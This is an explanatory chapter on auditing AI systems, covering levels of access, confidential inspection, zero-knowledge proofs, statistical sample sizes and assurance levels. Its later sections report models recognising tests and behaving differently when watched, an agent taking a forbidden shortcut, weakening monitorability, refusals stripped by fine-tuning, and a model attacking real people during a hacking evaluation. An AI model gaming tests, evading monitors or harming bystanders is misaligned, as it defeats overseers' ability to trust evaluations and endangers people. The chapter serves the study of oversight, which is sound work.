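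Governance covers who is responsible for each decision, how the company responds to incidents and what pressures its staff work under. Examining it also helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its writer's bonus depended on an early release.

Inspecting the whole company makes sense when the claim is about the whole company. The lender in the earlier example promised only that one model would not use postcodes, which an auditor could check without counting computers.

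### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | How the system treats the cases tested; that a failure exists | That no rare failure exists; how the company built the system |
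| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely a particular answer is, even a rare one | How the model behaves on questions nobody asked |
| White-box | Also examine and change the weights and internal computations | Whether strong attacks or further training bring out a hidden ability | Where the training data came from; what the developers knew |
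| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | What went into the model; whether staff followed a procedure | How the finished model behaves |

An auditor with black-box access can find bad answers but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible phrases. An auditor who tried a million of them a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Asking the model about its own behaviour is unreliable too, since Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations tend not to match their reasoning.

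Grey-box access helps most with rare answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question one time in 1,000, an auditor who asks 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing a "yes". If the developer shows the probabilities behind the answer, the auditor can read the 0.001 from a single query. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, including details of the model's size and design.

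With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures systematically. For an image classifier, the auditor calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the chance of an error. The auditor then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats the calculation. Someone with only black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but for an image of 10,000 pixels this simple method takes 10,001 queries per step. Text is harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a small amount, although researchers have found approximations that work.

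White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, but training on a small number of new examples can undo this. An auditor who removes the refusals this way learns what someone who stole the weights could use the model to do.

An auditor with white-box access can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues, who call such methods imperfect, give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to users who mention that they are conservative or liberal. A black-box auditor can only compare answers, but a white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than the answers alone that the chatbot does not pander in this way. But the information might be present in a form that the classifier missed,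 and even if the classifier succeeds, the model may not use the information.

Outside-the-box access can reveal the source of a problem. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook gave "reactions" to a post five times the weight of "likes" when ranking users' feeds. Its data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking objective earlier might have prompted the company to reconsider it.

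Documents and data cannot establish how a finished model behaves, because the same training data can produce different models. Suppose every past borrower with a high income also had a steady job and repaid, while every borrower with a low income had no steady job and defaulted. One model might learn to use only income, and another only job stability. Both fit the data perfectly, but they make different predictions for an applicant with a high income but no steady job. The auditor has to examine the lender's model to find out which rule it learned.

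Researchers use the labels for access less consistently than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues mostly as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone what auditors could see and do, so auditors should list this in their reports.

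Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But the longer an evaluation takes, the more likely it is that the developer will change the model before release, in which case the results apply to an older version.

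At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only an ordinary user's access. The exceptions that Brundage and colleagues knew of added little more than some limited documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and a single staff interview. Anthropic and OpenAI later began to let some evaluators work inside the company.

### Is black-box access enough?

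Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors who have only that miss rare failures, cannot see the causes and give developers little help in fixing what they find. They also warn of audit washing and worry that current practices will become rules. They note that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code.

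Cen and Alur conclude that the law should guarantee every auditor at least black-box access. The results apply to the particular system under audit, whereas the same data, code or design could have produced a different model. An auditor can also easily repeat the same test on several companies' systems, and again after a company redesigns its model, without seeing trade secrets. They consider access to the whole development process often unnecessary, partly because auditors who have many systems to check cannot tailor a procedure to each one.

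The two papers disagree less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. Cen and Alur write that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, and that it cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. They also accept that deeper access may make it clearer how to correct a fault. Casper and colleagues agree that querying a system is useful. They recommend deeper access when an audit requires more scrutiny, and call even this "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour.

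Much of the remaining disagreement about access arises because different claims require different levels of it. New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to measure how often a tool selects people from different groups. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who knows the right mix of applicants can estimate those rates from the tool's outputs alone. White-box access would add little. But black-box tests can't support a claim that a model contains no backdoor, however many times the auditor repeats them.

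Cen and Alur's point about attribution is a stronger argument against relying on documents than against white-box access, because an auditor with the weights can run the same queries. They also go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy, so the auditor may not know which model answered. A company could also deceive the auditor, as Volkswagen did with software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, a concern that the evaluator Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as an open problem.

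They also show how the law can affect a company's willingness to provide evidence. If an auditor must presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by supplying as little evidence as possible. Presuming noncompliance gives the company a reason to supply more. Brundage and colleagues would create a similar incentive by having auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already can.

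The AI Act makes source code harder to access than documents. Under Article 74, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems get full access to documentation and to the data used for training and testing, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only after a reasoned request and under two conditions, one of which is that they need it to assess conformity.

### Inspecting what a company keeps secret

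Companies have good reasons to restrict inspection. A leaked model could help criminals, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of spreading methods than auditors do, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

One solution is to run the auditor's software on the developer's servers. The auditor develops a test on a mock version of the model, then sends it to the developer, who runs it on the real model and returns the results. This lets the auditor study the model's internals without copying the weights. But the interface must restrict what it returns. If it showed that an internal signal of 2 became 6 after passing through a connection, the auditor could work out that the connection's weight was 3, and enough such results would reveal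 the model.

The auditor can also work at the company's offices, where the company supplies the computers and blocks wireless connections. On-site inspection is common in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Access may also be limited to a small team. In company mergers, for instance, a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Temporary accounts, logs of what auditors open, and non-disclosure agreements also protect confidential information.

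These restrictions can weaken an audit if they divide the work too finely. If one specialist sees only the filters and another only the storage of the weights, neither may notice how a weakness in one affects the other, so somebody has to combine their findings. Readers also need to know whether secrecy has hidden bad news. In one review for Anthropic, the evaluator METR read an unredacted document and could then report publicly on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

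Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

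### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* applies the method to a bank that wants to prove that its credit scores come from an approved model. Software first translates the model into a circuit, which is a long series of additions and multiplications. The bank then proves a statement of the form

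C(x, w) = y

Here C is the circuit, x is the input the auditor may see, w is what the bank keeps secret, and y is the result.

In a toy version, the bank multiplies an applicant's income in thousands by one secret weight and their years in the job by another, then adds the results. An applicant with an income of 30 and four years in the job scores 68. The bank proves that it knows weights for which 30*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ = 68. This alone doesn't show that the bank used its approved model, because many pairs of weights give the same score. So the bank must first register a hash of the approved model, and the proof must show that the weights match that hash, which it can't do if the bank has changed a weight.

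The proof reveals nothing more about the weights, although the scores themselves can, as they did for the housing council's rule.

In the paper's tests, proving one result from a small credit model took about 0.7 seconds and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. Running the model without a proof took 6.7 microseconds, so proving the result was roughly 100,000 times slower. The largest model tested had 3.5 million parameters, compared with billions in large language models, and each proof took almost eight seconds. The paper therefore recommends full proofs for occasional audits of individual results, and methods that need less computation for continuous checks. In the studies it cites, secure enclaves slow a model by a factor of about two at most, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

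Even a valid proof leaves several questions open:

- **Is this the model in use?** The bank could prove results from the approved model while scoring real customers with another. The paper calls this the "deployment integrity gap". Closing it requires separate evidence of which software is running.
- **Does the circuit match the original model?** The translation rounds numbers and can introduce errors of up to 0.1 percent. If the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50, an original score of 50.03 could become 49.98, turning an approval into a refusal.
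- **Are the inputs true?** The proof can show that the data came from an approved set, but not that the applicant's income was correct.
- **Is the rule a good one?** A correctly calculated score can still discriminate or predict defaults badly.

The auditor must also trust the cryptography and the computer that runs it. A company can prove only claims that someone can express as a calculation, which excludes claims such as "the company took reasonable care."

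### Interviews and site visits

Conversations with staff can reveal where a company's practice differs from its written procedures. Suppose the medicines company requires its head of safety to approve every release, and its files contain a signed approval for the latest version. When the auditor asks about the approval, the head of safety says that the marketing team had already announced the launch and nobody expected a refusal. The document is genuine, but the approval was a weaker safeguard than it seemed.

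Brundage and colleagues distinguish between interviews with executives, with the people who run a process, and with other staff. They also recommend walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work from start to finish. At the medicines company, the auditor could pick one patient's complaint about a wrong dose and ask each employee who handled it to show what they did. This could reveal that the complaint sat unread in an inbox for a month, which the auditor would not learn from the company's incident policy.

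Aviation offers evidence that such questions matter. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, attention turned to the Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the US regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39 percent of them had reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns, none of which would have appeared in the certificates they signed.

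The same fear can keep staff from speaking openly to an auditor, especially with a manager in the room. Interviewees may also misremember or defend their own decisions. An auditor therefore compares what several people say and checks it against records. Written assurances from the company give the auditor less information than interviews because they don't allow follow-up questions. For example, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is weaker evidence than the results themselves.

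Site visits let the auditor check documents against physical facts, such as the number of chips in a data centre or who can enter the room that holds them. A company that knows the date weeks ahead can prepare. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only in their highest level of assurance, a level they considered infeasible in January 2026.

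## Evaluation: when test results count as audit evidence

Interviews and site visits show how a company works, but an auditor usually has to test its AI system to find out how often it makes mistakes. In the earlier example, a company claimed that its medicines chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet. If an auditor asks the chatbot 50 questions about doses and all 50 answers stay within the limit, the auditor does not yet know whether this result supports the claim.

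### From a score to a finding

Owotogbe and colleagues expect an auditor to judge whether test results are adequate for the stated claim. For the chatbot, this takes five steps:

1. Property: no number of tests could establish "never", so the company restates the claim as a rate: fewer than 1 percent of the chatbot's answers to patients' questions about doses exceed the maximum.
2. Measure: an answer fails if a patient who followed it would take more than the leaflet allows. Someone has to apply this to unclear answers, such as advice to "take another if the pain persists".
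3. Sample: the auditor draws the test questions at random from those that patients have asked.
4. Threshold: before testing, the auditor decides how many tests to run and how many failures to accept.
5. Inference to real use: the auditor needs grounds to expect that the chatbot will answer future patients as it answered the test questions.

### Presumptions and the burden of proof

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. They compare this to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. The auditor of the chatbot could start from either of two presumptions:

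- Compliance: the failure rate is below 1 percent. The auditor then has to prove that it is not.
- Noncompliance: the failure rate is 1 percent or more. The company then has to supply enough evidence to disprove this.

The auditor also sets a tolerance, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the presumption when it is true. Statisticians often choose 5 percent. Finally, the auditor needs a statistical model, because the chance of error is undefined without assumptions about how the evidence arises, such as where the test questions come from.

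The 50 correct answers do not overturn either presumption, so the auditor's conclusion depends on which one the auditor starts with. An auditor who presumes compliance has no reason to doubt it and reports that the chatbot complies. An auditor who presumes noncompliance calculates the chance that a chatbot that fails exactly 1 percent of the time would pass all 50 tests. That chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, which is far above the 5 percent tolerance, so this auditor reports that the company has not shown that the chatbot complies.

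With only 50 tests, a false presumption of compliance is also hard to overturn. A chatbot that recommends an overdose in 1 percent of its answers, which is the limit, has about a 9 percent chance of failing at least two tests and a 1.4 percent chance of failing at least three. An auditor who accepts at most a 5 percent risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption therefore needs three failures to reject it. A chatbot that recommends an overdose in 5 percent of its answers would fail fewer than three tests, and so pass, in 54 percent of such audits.

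The auditor could call the claim undecidable, one of the three verdicts that Zhao and colleagues propose. That would be the most accurate report, but a regulator that must either allow or ban the chatbot still needs a default. Cen and Alur say that the right presumption may vary with the context, and that the law can shift the burden of proof to the company if it would be too heavy for the auditor. In the chatbot's case, the argument for shifting it is strong because the company can run more tests cheaply and an overdose can be fatal.

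The presumption also determines what "statistically significant" means. A significant result can only reject the null hypothesis, not confirm it. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on hiring tools calls for statistically significant audits without specifying a null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data until the result becomes significant would be a mistake, because any significant result would be a false positive.

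### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system passes all 50 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all, so the auditor can rule out higher rates at that confidence level. Lower rates remain possible, including many above 1 percent. For more than about 30 tests, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

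| Tests, all passed | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Supports "below 1 percent"? | Supports "below 1 in 10,000"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | No | No |
| 150 | 2.0% | No | No |
| 300 | 0.99% | Yes | No |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Yes | No |
| 30,000 | Just under 0.01% | Yes | Yes |

The smallest sufficient number for a limit of 1 percent is 299. A stricter tolerance of 1 percent would raise it to 459.

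Claims about rarer failures take much longer to test. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to check each answer, 300 tests take 50 hours and 30,000 take 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A busy system may still need the stricter claim. If a chatbot answers 100,000 dosing questions a day and 1 percent of its answers recommend an overdose, it recommends 1,000 overdoses a day.

Requiring a perfect score can also cause good systems to fail the audit. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would fail at least one of 300 tests 78 percent of the time. The auditor can allow one failure, but then needs 473 tests to keep the same tolerance.

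The auditor has to make this choice before testing. Suppose the auditor plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 473. A chatbot that fails exactly 1 percent of the time can now pass with either no failures in 299 tests or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits cause the same problem on a larger scale, especially when nobody knows in advance how many there will be. If a company submits 20 versions of a chatbot, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one passes 299 tests without a failure. A company that tests privately and submits only its best run gains the same advantage. The auditor therefore needs a record of every run, including abandoned runs.

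### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the test questions are representative of real use. Suppose one question in ten concerns a child, and the chatbot recommends too much in 15 percent of those answers but makes no mistakes about adults. Its overall failure rate is 1.5 percent, above the limit. An auditor who asks 300 questions about adults will find no failures, while one who draws 300 questions at random from real use has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

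A representative sample may still be too small to support claims about a subgroup. About 30 of the 300 random questions would concern children. If the chatbot answered all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for questions about children would still be 9.5 percent. To support a claim that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of these questions, it would need to answer 299 of them without a failure.

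The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor could write 50 questions and reword each one five times to make 300. If the chatbot always gets all six versions of a question right or all six wrong, the auditor has in effect run only 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8 percent instead of 0.99 percent.

Auditors sometimes break these assumptions for good reason. Cen and Alur note that an auditor who chooses each question in light of earlier answers is more likely to detect noncompliance. For example, if the chatbot gives an uncertain answer about a child's dose, the auditor can ask the next ten questions about children. This is an efficient way to refute a claim that the chatbot never fails, but the share of failures it finds will probably exceed the rate in ordinary use. To get both kinds of evidence, an auditor can use a random sample to estimate the rate and a separate search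 to find the worst failures.

### Does the test measure the property in the claim?

A large, random sample is of little use if the auditor measures the wrong thing. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises claims, based on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions, that models have achieved general reasoning. The medicines company might similarly cite a pass in a pharmacy exam as evidence that its chatbot gives safe advice. But exam questions include all the facts needed to answer them, while a worried parent may misspell the drug and leave out the child's weight. The chatbot could therefore do well on the exam and still give that parent a dangerous answer.

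In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for designing more relevant tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets" (quoted by Zhao and colleagues). Its four-stage method starts from an organisation's own objectives and produces an assessment made up of "events", which, together with measuring tools, supply data on the concepts of interest. For the chatbot, an event might be an afternoon in which pharmacists pose as patients. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

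Results from a test designed for one organisation are harder to compare with those from other organisations. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend using standardised measures and benchmarks where they exist, so that results can be compared across systems and audits. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would want both companies to have used the same test, but that test might not suit either chatbot's patients. An auditor with enough time can run a standard test for comparison and a tailored one to check the claim being audited.

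This recommendation is one of 43 requirements for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from 74 publications. In their survey of 128 practitioners, 81 percent of the ratings expressed agreement with the requirements. The survey shows only what the 8 percent of invited practitioners who replied consider important. The researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

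A useless system can score well on some measures. A chatbot that tells every patient to ask a pharmacist would pass all 300 tests because it never recommends an overdose. An auditor can guard against this by also measuring how many questions the chatbot answers helpfully. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly want auditors to record how the property under test may conflict with others, such as accuracy, privacy or cost. Zhao and colleagues ask evaluators to compare each result with a trivial baseline. Suppose a company sells a tool that detects AI agents with more permissions than they need, and reports that it classified 91 of 100 test cases correctly. If 90 of those agents had excessive permissions, a tool that flagged every agent would have classified 90 cases correctly.

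The person marking the answers can also make mistakes. If the pharmacist misses one overdose in five, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 percent will appear to fail only 0.8 percent of the time, and the auditor will need 373 clean tests instead of 299. The auditor can estimate how many failures a marker misses by slipping in some answers known to be wrong.

### The tested version, the deployed version and the second run

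Test results apply only to the version the auditor tested. For a claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues require records from actual use that identify the model, the definitions of the tools it can call, and each control, such as an approval step. All of these must match the versions in force, because the medicines company could keep the same model but replace its database of leaflets.

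That database may also belong to someone else. The practitioners whom Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed pointed out that the 43 requirements did not cover components that outsiders supply and control, so the researchers added a 44th. If the supplier of the leaflets changes their format, the chatbot may misread doses even though the medicines company has changed nothing.

Auditors can retest less by working out what a change could affect. If the supplier updates 20 leaflets, the auditor can retest only the questions about those 20 drugs. If the company replaces the model, any answer could change, so the auditor has to repeat the whole test.

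Another evaluator should also be able to repeat the test. Zhao and colleagues require a "pinned rerun" for evaluation claims, in which the evaluator fixes the versions of everything involved. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a second run may give a different score. If the chatbot fails two of 300 tests in one run and five in the next, chance could easily explain the difference, but a jump from two to 30 probably means something else has changed.

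A successful rerun confirms the result only for the same version and tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, the evidence for an evaluation claim cannot establish that the result transfers to a new deployment. A hospital abroad, where leaflets set different limits and patients use other names for the same drugs, would need its own tests.

### When a model recognises a test

Auditors of the most capable AI models can no longer assume that the object of the audit does not notice them, as auditors of bridges and bank accounts can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. Models have also become better at recognising tests. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went within a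 few months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether this recognition made its models behave better or worse, or by how much. In 43 percent of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 percent.

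Two attempts to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested produced conflicting results. One of them, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when an added sentence told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The usual effect may also be smaller, because the researcher chose the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier work.

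In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined how AI agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation.

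The two results may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded to that hint and not to being tested. This remains unsettled because the two studies used different models and tasks. Given both results, an auditor cannot assume that recognising a test always makes a model look better.

### What a clean result is then worth

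The sample-size formula assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. In the worst case for the auditor, the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, so only the tests it fails to detect are informative. If it detects 90 percent of 300 tests, 30 are informative. Passing all 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent on its failure rate in real use, compared with 0.99 percent if all 300 were informative. The auditor would need about 3,000 tests with no failures to bring the bound back below 1 percent.

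The true bound probably lies between these figures, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The auditor cannot just exclude the tests that the model mentioned recognising, because it may have recognised others without mentioning it. A clean result is therefore still some evidence of good behaviour, but the auditor cannot calculate its strength from the number of tests alone.

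Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's evaluations of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. OpenAI's results suggest that tests may overstate how often a model fails in use, but a failure still shows that the model can behave this way.

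To account for models recognizing tests, auditors can run the same test under different descriptions and report how much the results change, which would supply the estimate missing from Anthropic's report. They can also make tests more like ordinary work. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the researcher's purpose-built tests, but it did cheat on a standard programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a trap.

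Records of real use provide a more direct check. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluation and production, but an outside auditor would need access to the company's logs to do the same, and those may contain customers' private data. The auditor must also judge which real situations are comparable to the tests. If users rarely give an agent the chance to do serious damage, a good record in production is weak evidence of how it would act if it had that chance.

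Some companies use a second AI model to review a deployed model's actions and written reasoning. This could catch failures that tests missed, but it is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties such monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Where possible, an auditor can look for evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour. The medicines company could add a filter that compares every dose in an answer with the leaflet and blocks any that is too high. The auditor can feed the filter 300 answers that contain overdoses and count how many get through. A filter that only compares two numbers cannot behave differently during a test, so the usual formula applies, provided that the 300 answers resemble the overdoses that the chatbot would recommend.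 The filter would miss an answer that tells a patient to "take a few more", because it contains no number to compare.

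## How much confidence an audit conclusion carries

An auditor of the medicines chatbot can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, but no formula gives such a bound for evidence from interviews and company documents. Two auditors could both report that they found no problems, one after three weeks of reading documents and the other after a year inside the company. Accountants mark this difference with two levels of assurance, each with its own wording.

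### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under the IAASB's standard, every practitioner runs some risk of approving information that is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. A limited assurance engagement allows a higher risk, but the practitioner must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

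The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contain model wording for reasonable and limited assurance. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance writes that "in our opinion" a company's report is fairly presented in all material respects. A practitioner giving limited assurance writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that it is not. The value of the second statement depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked for problems. A limited assurance report must therefore summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

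A practitioner giving limited assurance may rely more on questioning staff, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. Suppose the medicines company states that its staff reviewed all 2,000 complaints about the chatbot last year, but in fact they missed 40. Checking 25 complaints at random gives an auditor about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one that nobody reviewed. Checking 150 raises the chance to about 96 percent.

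If a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a gap this large, and no chance of a smaller one, a clean result from the first auditor lowers the 20 percent to 13 percent. A clean result from the second lowers it to about 1 percent. In practice, readers rarely have a reliable starting figure, and the IAASB says the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified.

The auditor also has to decide whether a gap of 40 complaints is material, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions. It probably isn't material to a reader who wants to know roughly how busy the complaints team was. It would be if the 40 included every report of a poisoned child. Small errors can also be material when combined, so the auditor keeps a list of all uncorrected errors that are not clearly trivial.

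When the evidence does not justify a clean conclusion, the practitioner can approve the information "except for" a stated matter (a qualified conclusion) or reject it (an adverse conclusion). If the practitioner could not get enough evidence and thinks the possible effects are both material and pervasive, they give a disclaimer, which resembles the "undecidable" verdict for claims about AI agents.

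Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test only a selection of items and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The example reports for both levels of assurance also include a warning that fraud is harder to detect than error, because fraud may involve forgery, collusion or deliberate omissions.

### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models: limited, moderate, high and very high assurance.

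| Level | Duration and access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | The auditor's own tests, a review of documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; intentional concealment |
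| AAL-2 | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
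| AAL-4 | Continuous; full access for several independent teams | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The sample conclusions become stronger at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor reports finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system "can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor has reproduced the company's own tests of its model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor confirms that the company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor confirms that the company kept to agreed restrictions on training models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

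AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, but only AAL-3 and AAL-4 aim to rule out deception. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the medicines company told its auditor about one chatbot but secretly sold another without the dose filter, an AAL-2 auditor could establish that the first chatbot works as described and never learn of the second. An AAL-3 auditor might notice that the company uses more computing power than the first chatbot requires.

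AAL-3 still requires trust that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high, such as when verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They propose AAL-4 for such cases.

The lowest level, AAL-1, is weak by accountants' standards. Under the IAASB's rules, a company's written statements cannot replace other evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to obtain. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields, but consider it better than a company's self-assessment. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

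### Forecasts and practice

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already reach AAL-1. They forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, and thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

Much outside testing still resembles AAL-1. OpenAI describes its external testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes further and assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered more than public products, as AAL-2 requires, but its window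 was only one month, which is closer to AAL-1.

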